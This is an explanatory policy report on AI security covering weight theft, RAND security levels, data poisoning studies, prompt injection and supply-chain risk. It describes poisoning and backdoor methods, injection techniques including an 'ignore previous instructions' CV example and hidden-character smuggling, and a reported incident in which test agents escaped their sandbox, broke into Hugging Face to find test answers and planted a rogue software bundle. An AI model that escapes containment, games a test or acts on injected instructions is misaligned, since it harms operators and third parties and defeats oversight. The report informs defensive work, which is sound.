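# Securing AI systems: cybersecurity policy and the competitive position of democratic economies

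## What is being protected, and why is it a matter for government?

AI security is the protection of artificial-intelligence systems against theft, tampering and disruption. It grew out of ordinary computer security and still relies on the same measures, such as access rules, software updates and staff vetting, but it protects a newer kind of asset. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. These are expensive to produce but are stored as a file, and anyone who copies that file can run the model, alter it and train away its safeguards without paying for any of the research.

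Governments care about securing AI systems partly for defence, because the strongest models can find flaws in software that its owners thought was safe. They also care about markets. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* site states that the builder of the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards". This is a slogan and may be wrong, but it explains why officials discuss stolen models and market share together.

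On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". An "SI system" in a recent federal paper is therefore an AI system. This has made American documents on the subject harder to read, because elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond the human. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December.

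### The parts of an AI system

Developers start with training data, the text, images and records a model learns from. Their code runs the training, which produces the model's weights, and later serves the finished model to customers. Developers also rely on research know-how, the methods that make one laboratory's models better or cheaper than another's. Servers full of specialised chips do the computing. Customers' programs reach the model through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers. Many developers now also connect models to tools such as email accounts, databases and web browsers, making them agents, which can act as well as answer.

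Security engineers want three properties from each part: confidentiality (only authorized people can see it), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (it works when its users need it). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) builds on similar ideas. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life at which they occur. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a new draft open for comment until 18 December, keeps that scheme. Robust Intelligence (2024), a company that helped write an earlier edition, lists the attacker's goals as availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise.

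| Part | If confidentiality fails | If integrity fails | If availability fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outsiders obtain private records or expensive collections | Planted material makes the resulting model misbehave (data poisoning) | The developer cannot train or retrain on time |
| Code | Rivals learn how the system works and where it is weak | Hidden changes spoil a training run or let an attacker in | Training or service stops until engineers rebuild |
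| Weights | The thief can run the model and remove its safeguards | The model carries hidden behaviour that its users do not expect | Without a spare copy, the developer has nothing to sell |
| Research know-how | Rivals can build better models of their own | Researchers build on false results | Methods leave with the only people who understood them |
| Servers | Intruders read weights and customers' requests | Intruders run their own programs or switch off monitoring | Customers lose service and research halts |
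| API | Outsiders read other customers' requests | Customers receive altered answers | A flood of requests shuts out paying customers |
| Connected tools | The model passes private files to a stranger | Instructions hidden in a web page make the model delete records or send money (prompt injection) | Work that depends on the tool stops |

A rival can use the API to collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them. This practice, called distillation, fits the table poorly because it doesn't require unauthorized access to any system.

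A developer can restart a crashed server, or retrain a poisoned model once someone notices the poisoning, but cannot recall a stolen file. Because theft leaves the original in place, the developer may not know it has happened. This is why model weights get so much attention. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation.

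Know-how may be worth as much as model weights, and it is harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), argues that stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model using people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole that technique before it was published would have had no finished product, but would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models.

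Stealing training methods can give a country a large advantage. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year. Developers also increased the computing they put into their leading models about fivefold a year, so effective computing grew roughly fifteenfold a year. A country short of chips could make up part of its disadvantage by stealing the methods behind the efficiency gains. However, a training recipe is of little use to a thief without data, engineers and many chips, unless the thief sells it to someone who has them.

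Keeping methods secret depends on people, because researchers carry them in their heads as well as in code, documents and messages. Some are short enough to overhear in a phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that cyber controls alone cannot protect these methods.

### Closed and open-weight models

A developer decides how much to keep secret for each model. The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and everyone else sends requests through a service. This lets the developer watch for misuse, cut off a customer, repair a fault for all users at once and charge for each request. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them on their own machines and change them. The training data and code may still be secret, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open-source.

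Making a model free to download removes the risk of theft, but users still need to know that their copy is genuine and that nobody has added hidden behaviour to it. Publication also improves availability for users, since a company with its own copy does not depend on the developer's servers or goodwill. But if a published model turns out to be dangerous, neither its developer nor any government can withdraw the copies.

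The weights also reveal some of the know-how, because experts can infer part of a model's design from them. Developers have choices between the extremes, such as offering a closed model only to a few approved customers.

### Three subjects that share a name

Official papers on "AI and cybersecurity" often fail to distinguish between three topics. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), gives each a label. "Secure" means protecting AI systems. "Defend" means using AI to protect computers, for instance by identifying real intrusions among many alerts. "Thwart" means preparing for attackers who use AI. NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026 to prepare the next version.

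The three are easily confused. Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework*, from February 2026, mentions data poisoning as a risk to AI systems and then turns to a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic, a leading American developer, said suspected Chinese hackers had used its AI tool to automate 80 to 90% of that campaign. Unlike data poisoning, which is an attack on an AI system, the campaign used one to attack other people's computers, so cleaner training data would not have protected the victims.

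This report is about securing AI systems. It discusses attackers' use of AI as a reason to guard a model or delay its release, since anyone who steals a model that can break into networks can use it for attacks. It also discusses defensive use, because keeping a model secret limits how many defenders can benefit from it.

A newer problem fits none of NIST's labels neatly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) deals with "control incidents", in which an AI agent breaks its operator's restrictions although neither the operator nor any attacker told it to. (The NSA is the American signals-intelligence agency, and CISA is the civilian agency for cybersecurity.) Nobody has stolen anything in such a case, but some of the precautions against theft still help, such as limiting what a training server can connect to.

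### Who the attackers are

How much protection a developer needs depends on which attackers it expects. RAND's 2024 study set out five classes of attacker, called operational capacities and numbered OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse these classes.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; skilled hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
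| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on minor jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

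RAND also defines security levels, SL1 to SL5, for the defences that would probably stop each class of attacker. Insiders are hard to place in the table. A disgruntled researcher, for example, has little money and no team but already has access. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because a robust defence against them costs about as much as one against a criminal syndicate.

Budgets understate the gap between a gang and a state. An OC4 operation's $10 million, spread over 100 people for a year, comes to $100,000 each, which is an ordinary payroll. A gang with the same money would still lack a state's legal cover, intercepted communications and trained spies. RAND estimates that the leading countries can mount more than 100 such operations a year.

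Many attacks don't require a highly capable attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 specialists, who judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These are opinions, not a count of break-ins, but they suggest that a company worried about foreign intelligence services should first check who can still log in to its systems.

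### Why a firm may spend too little

Developers have good reasons of their own to guard their models, but the usual argument for government involvement comes from economics. When a factory pollutes a river, people downstream bear part of the cost, which the factory's prices do not reflect. Economists call this a negative externality. Lawfare applies the idea to cybersecurity, because a firm with weak security also puts at risk people who have no say in how much it spends on security.

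Ordinary data breaches provide some evidence for this. EconoFact's *How Much Do Cybersecurity Breaches Really Cost and Why Does It Matter?* reports that almost all studies of share prices find only a small, short-lived fall after a breach. Much of the cost falls on customers, banks and payment networks. Responsibility can be just as widely spread. The thieves who broke into the American retailer Target in 2013 first used login details stolen from its heating and air-conditioning contractor.

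Suppose a security measure costs a hypothetical company $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%. The expected yearly saving is the loss from a theft multiplied by the 8-percentage-point fall in its probability.

- If a theft would cost the firm $100 million, the measure saves the firm 0.08 × $100 million = $8 million a year. That is less than $20 million, so the firm does not buy it.
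- If the same theft would cost society as a whole $1 billion, the measure saves 0.08 × $1 billion = $80 million a year, four times its price. Society would want the firm to buy it.

The firm is acting rationally, since the measure would be worth buying only if its own loss from a theft exceeded $250 million, the point at which 8% of the loss equals the price. A government could get the firm to adopt the measure by paying a subsidy of a little over $12 million a year, by making the firm liable for at least another $150 million of the damage, or by requiring the measure.

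The argument is sound, but it depends on the $1 billion figure, which nobody has a good way to measure. The harm from a theft depends on the thief. A commercial rival may take the developer's customers, in which case the developer bears most of the loss and has good reason to pay for protection. An intelligence service may take no customers and cause harm outside the firm instead. Evidence from retailers is of little help here, because a retailer still has its business after its customers' card numbers are stolen. Some developers also win customers by being secure, particularly banks and armies, and so may spend more on security than the sum above implies.

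The measure may also cost more than $20 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protection against the strongest states to require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, all of which slow the work. If the delay in the example cost more than a further $60 million a year, the measure would not be worthwhile even for society as a whole. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, told an industry audience in February that the administration wants to ensure "security is not viewed as a friction point for innovation", Washington Technology reported. That seems achievable for basic precautions, but the strictest measures do slow the work, and somebody has to decide how much delay to accept.

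Even if firms paid the full cost of every theft, government would have a second reason to act, because companies cannot run counter-intelligence services. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies may be unable to take some of the strongest security measures without government help. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, asserting that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its frontier models, meaning those at or near the best performance available. He adds that adversaries could probably plant hidden behaviour in them too. Mahmood writes for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and supports these claims with no test or audit, so his essay is better evidence of how the American right currently views the problem than of how secure the companies are.

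### What governments can do

Governments have six main policy tools. Guidance describes good practice that firms are free to ignore, such as the ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. Mandatory rules carry penalties and may require firms, for example, to adopt particular safeguards or report attacks promptly. Procurement lets governments use their buying power by refusing to buy from suppliers whose security falls short. Information sharing lets agencies and companies warn each other about attackers and weaknesses. Export controls require a licence to send goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Subsidies pay part of the cost of security itself or of the industry that needs it.

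Writing a rule is easier than ensuring compliance with it. RAND researchers who studied compliance in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors found four things essential: a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Voluntary practices provide at most one of these, the clear requirements.

These levers also affect commercial leadership, which this report discusses using the terms "democratic economies" and "state-led". The democratic economies are the United States and those of its allies that have elected governments and mostly private AI developers, including the EU's members, Britain, Japan and South Korea. They compete with one another as well as with China, and they disagree about regulation. Development is state-led to the extent that government plans, money, procurement or direction shape what firms build. Every large country's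 AI development is state-led to some degree. The White House, for example, promotes the Genesis Mission, which joins 15 federal agencies with industry and the national laboratories, and a programme to export American chips, models and standards to allies. China's leading developers include private companies, so calling the country's AI development state-led does not establish how much of their work the state directs.

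## How are AI systems attacked in use and in training?

An attacker who cannot steal a model may still be able to change what it does. Data poisoning corrupts the model's weights during training. Prompt injection misdirects a finished model without changing its weights, and the harm usually comes through the tools the model can use. Supply-chain compromise reaches a developer or its customers through a third-party product or service they trust, such as a software library, a downloaded model file or a hosting service. It can affect the code, the servers or the weights.

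### Data poisoning

Large language models learn from text gathered mostly from the public web, too much for anyone to read through. An attacker who poisons this data usually wants to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors because testers don't know which trigger to try.

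In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the share of training data an attacker poisons hardly matters. Researchers used to measure poisoning by that share, which made large models look fairly safe. An attacker who needed to poison a tenth of a percent of a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would have to plant about 155,000 documents. The team, mostly from Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They seeded each training set with 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

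The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant or fits it to a task. The backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

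250 documents may not be enough to corrupt a commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more useful backdoor may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later training that makes a model safe and helpful, and in one of their experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set and past the developer's filters. Getting them onto the web is probably not the hard part, since the paper cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that a huge training set protects a model by diluting the malicious documents.

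Mixing poisoned training data with ordinary data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A model can pick up a habit from the outputs of a copy of itself even when readers can see no trace of the habit in them, but a second copy trained on these lists alone still answered in English. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

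Clarke and colleagues propose that the clean lists work by contrast. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the name Michael always occur together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with German. Training links German to the task, the more prominent feature, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve continuing number lists, so the German never appears there. The clean lists contain the task without the German habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Longer training doesn't explain the effect, since the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German.

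They express this in a simple statistical model. The fraction of the habit that appears when someone uses the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q (from 0 to 1) how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constant a measures how strongly training resists tying the habit to the task, and c how strongly it resists tying it to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 76%. That is close to what happened, but the researchers picked the constants for illustration, so the match is no test of the theory. The formula also fails to explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the habit from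 poisoned lists alone once it had about 50,000 of them.

The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. In a small image classifier, adding clean pictures raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. In a more worrying test, the poisoned examples were answers that cheat on a task's marking scheme, each paired with an instruction to do whatever passes. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned (roughly, harmful or hostile) answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When the cheating answers made up only a fifth of the training set, the rate was 15.7%.

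The researchers used small models, built the poison themselves, and tested only fine-tuning. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When general-purpose instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German disappeared. But developers do mix similar data from several sources, and they would naturally check each batch before mixing. A batch could pass that check and still do harm in the mixture. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a batch's source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing, but they have not tested this.

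### Prompt injection

A chatbot's user can type an attack directly. Indirect attacks are more serious. The attacker writes something that the model will later read while working for somebody else. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, which the model may do.

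David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who thought they already knew this problem. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. For nearly 30 years, attackers have typed SQL commands into web forms that ask for, say, a surname, and carelessly written programs have pasted the input into a command and run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database treats the surname as data whatever it contains.

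A language model has no equivalent of the database's barrier between instructions and data. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens, and only predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give their own instructions priority. Both make the model less likely to follow instructions hidden in the CV, but neither guarantees that it won't. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

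In October 2025, a security researcher found that Google's Gemini assistant would read instructions hidden in an email or calendar invitation, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025). The technique, called ASCII smuggling, uses characters that a screen does not display but a model still receives. When a user asks Gemini to summarize an invitation that looks normal, Gemini also takes in the hidden instructions and could then pass private information to a stranger.

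Google classed this as social engineering, a trick played on a person, and left users responsible for avoiding it. That is hard to accept, since the user can't see the text and has done nothing careless. Six months later, Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, treated indirect injection as a continuing threat that the company has to manage, not a problem it can solve once.

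### How well do models resist injection?

How AI systems are attacked depends heavily on who is attacking and how many tries they get. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several leading developers and the British and American government AI institutes. For a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Participants usually had to conceal the attack as well as cause harm. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

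Every model failed against some attacks. The attacks' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for this kind of one-turn attack. Even at 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent.

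Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much harder to attack than others. In figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first try and 78.6% by the 200th. With the safeguards on, 57.1% still succeeded by the 200th.

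Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Web browsing is probably hard to secure because, as Anthropic points out, any page, advertisement or script can carry instructions, and the agent can click, fill in forms and download files. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that attackers given 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates that model the company's most robust so far on an outside test of indirect injection.

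In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a stronger attacker to test whether these results mean the problem is nearly over. They set 16 AI agents, in eight teams, to work on each target. The agents tried different wordings, saw the results, shared notes and copied whatever was working, for up to 320 tries in total. The table gives the percentage of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted the attack.

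| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 tries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared perfect against weaker attackers, but not against one as capable as itself. A good score therefore depends on the attackers available at the time, and it can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The three lowest-ranked models are Chinese open-weight models, but an older Gemini did no better against the strongest attacker, so the results don't divide neatly between open and closed models.

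The risk in practice may be lower than the table suggests. The researchers asked for harmless actions, such as making an assistant that was booking a tutoring session record someone's blood pressure, and a model may be less suspicious of these than of a request to send money. They also switched off the protections that Google runs around Gemini. In a separate test, they left those protections on and used a different attacker, GLM-5.3, against Gemini 3.6 Flash. It succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. Because this test used different scenarios and a smaller budget, it doesn't show how much the protections contributed.

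### Supply-chain compromise

A tampered model file can do harm in two ways. Some file formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. An attacker can also alter the weights to give the model a backdoor without harming the computer. Software libraries have long carried a similar risk, because a developer who installs one package usually installs many others written by strangers. Hosting platforms concentrate the risk, because whoever controls a popular one could replace files that thousands of organisations download.

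In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, without any human telling them to. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system of unknown origin had entered part of its network. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

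OpenAI described how the agents did this in a later technical report. The test machines had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages through an internal server. Agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and found its users' login credentials exposed on the public web. On 11 July one agent uploaded a dataset built so that Hugging Face's machines revealed internal credentials when they processed it. Other agents built on this until they could run their own commands. In under 13 hours they went from access to one data-processing worker to administrator access across several groups of machines, and eventually downloaded four private code repositories.

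Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published software was clean. So the incident was a breach of shared infrastructure that could have become a supply-chain attack on everyone downstream, and as far as anyone has found, it did not. (When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the material. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead.)

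Inside OpenAI, the agents came closer to a textbook software supply-chain attack. One agent made the package server store its own software bundle under the name of a trusted one. Any test machine that requested the trusted bundle would have run the agent's program instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it.

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and investigators found agents using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. On-call staff nevertheless advised that the test need not stop. After an outage, OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, blocked the flaw it had found, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI linked its agents to it.

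### What defenders can prevent and what they can only contain

Ordinary cybersecurity can prevent most supply-chain attacks. Developers can check a digital signature before loading a file, use file formats that cannot carry code, process strangers' uploads on machines that hold no useful passwords, and cancel credentials that leak. These measures would not have stopped every step in July, because nobody knew about some of the flaws, but the exposed credentials and the alert that did not halt the test were familiar security failures.

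The dependable measures against prompt injection limit what a deceived model can do. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because an outsider can talk it into using powers the outsider lacks. He recommends that a model reading material from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant summarising a stranger's invitation could not then open the user's other mail or send anything. He also advises logging failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually need several tries, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

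The rule forbids much of what makes an assistant appealing, which is that it can read a message from outside and act on it with the user's own files and accounts. Judging each action separately isn't enough either. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are each routine but together amount to ransomware.

Checks outside the model can still be very effective for narrow purposes. In tests reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter on the model's output let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks, whereas every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds. The attackers in these tests addressed the model directly, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that read outside material and take actions.

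Data poisoning has no dependable defence yet. Developers can control who edits a private dataset and vet the contractors who supply it, but they cannot do the same for the web. Filters look for suspicious content, so they can miss data like the lists of numbers that produced the German backdoor. Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but nobody can say in advance how much is enough. Restricting the model's tools limits the damage here too, but a poisoned model can still give bad advice or write subtly faulty code. A signature does not protect a customer who downloads a model that was poisoned before the publisher signed it, because the signature confirms only who published the file and that nobody has altered it since.

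## Can a company keep a foreign state from stealing its model?

A company probably cannot yet stop a state that makes stealing its model one of its top priorities. RAND (2024) set out five security levels, now the usual standard for this problem, and concluded that reaching the top level, SL5, was "currently not possible". Engineers have since worked out how to reach SL5 for some uses of a model, but with restrictions that few commercial services could accept. Lower levels would stop most thieves, so companies mainly have to decide which level to aim for, and governments how much to help.

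Stealing weights saves the thief the cost of training them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation, by contrast, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

To sell access to a model, a company has to keep copies of its weights on many servers that customers can reach, at least indirectly, through the internet. Its researchers need copies too. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them before computing with them. A thief needs only one badly guarded copy, and fixing the security flaw afterward doesn't undo the theft.

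Leading models are hard to steal partly because they are so large. They take up a terabyte or more, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorise that much or read it out over the phone. Moving it out of a building unnoticed is also hard, and much of RAND's scheme is designed to make it harder.

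### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They range from guessing a password to sending soldiers into a data centre, and most have precedents. One uses a $180 USB cable that gives whoever planted it full control of a computer, while another, distillation, requires no break-in.

The specialists rated how feasible each method was for each of the five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. RAND used these ratings to choose the defences for each security level. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

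| Level | Should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, prompt software updates, basic encryption, a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; physical login keys; outside testing; security staff on call day and night |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; staff screening; two independent layers of defence |
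| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; about 100 security staff; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Complete isolation from outside networks, or sealed devices that run the model but cannot release its weights; armed guards; eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. A company needs more layers against states because states hold stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and may be able to get through several defences at once.

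RAND's specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

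### A bribed engineer

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants a one-terabyte model and finds an engineer at the company who is short of money. The recruiter doesn't have to mention a foreign government. RAND notes that spies can pose as anyone and fit their story to the target. If the engineer thinks the company is too secretive, the recruiter might pose as a campaigner for openness.

At SL1, the engineer copies the weights and leaves. The log records which account opened them, so the company may eventually work out what happened. SL2 makes copying harder because the weights never reach a laptop and every sensitive action is logged. But the whole development team still has access, and the engineer's login key is valid. RAND says explicitly that SL2 does not cover insiders.

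SL3 is the first level that seriously obstructs the plan, because even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. One arrangement lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights but limits how much data they can take out, for instance to 1 GB per researcher per month. At that rate, the engineer would need more than 80 years to extract a terabyte. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, since a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. A tenfold reduction would cut the time to about eight years.

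Fifty researchers leaking together could move the same 100 GB in two months, so the individual quota isn't enough. RAND also suggests capping everyone's combined output, for example below 1% of the weights' size a year. The theft would then take ten years, no matter how many people took part.

The engineer could try to remove the limit instead. SL3 requires two people to approve any change to the code that guards the weights, but a spy who has also taken over a colleague's computer could propose a change and approve it overnight. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours so that other people see the change before it takes effect. It also builds the limit into hardware, such as cables that can carry only so much data, so no software change can lift it. SL4 bans phones and USB sticks near the machines, and no two employees can reach the machines without someone else's approval.

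At SL5, nobody works on the system alone. A foreign intelligence service could still gain by paying an engineer to describe the defences, but to steal the model it would now need several accomplices, a tampered chip, or a way to read the machines' electrical emissions from outside.

The output limits, which provide much of the protection in this example, caused heated debate among RAND's specialists. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would be ineffective and ruin legitimate work. The specialists had a similar argument over whether the number of people with access has to fall to the low tens. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is valuable. With this technology, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read. It was not ready for use at scale in 2024.

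### Ideas are harder to lock up

A training method contains far less data than a model, so a cable that would take ten years to leak the model can leak the method in seconds. RAND's later study of the theft of training methods, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, therefore adds six routes to the earlier list, for a total of 44. The additions include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing researchers out in conversation, and approaching former employees. The specialists consulted for the study worried most about human spying, including the collection of information that staff unintentionally reveal at conferences.

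Many of the defences for weights don't work for researchers' ideas. A company can ban weights from laptops, but researchers write and discuss their ideas on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead rely mainly on compartments, which divide knowledge so that each person has only the part they need. At their second level, staff do this informally. The third level adds written lists of who may know what, and the fourth separates the compartments with encryption, so that one planted employee cannot collect everything. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

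This is a strange way to run a research laboratory, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different teams. The fourth level also adds rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and compulsory holidays, during which a colleague may notice something odd in the absent person's work. The fifth bans remote work on protected methods and includes living quarters on site. Most of the specialists who favoured such measures, and most who stressed the burden, agreed that the measures were both burdensome and needed against a state, but they disagreed about whether any particular idea was worth that burden.

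Companies can choose different security levels for different assets, such as the fourth level for model weights and the second for methods. But AI tools may undermine efforts to keep secrets within teams. For example, a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase can accidentally reveal one team's secrets to another.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic is the clearest case because it once made its own progress conditional on security. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. In May 2025, the company began applying its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop criminals and corporate spies, but did not claim that it would stop a state that singled the company out.

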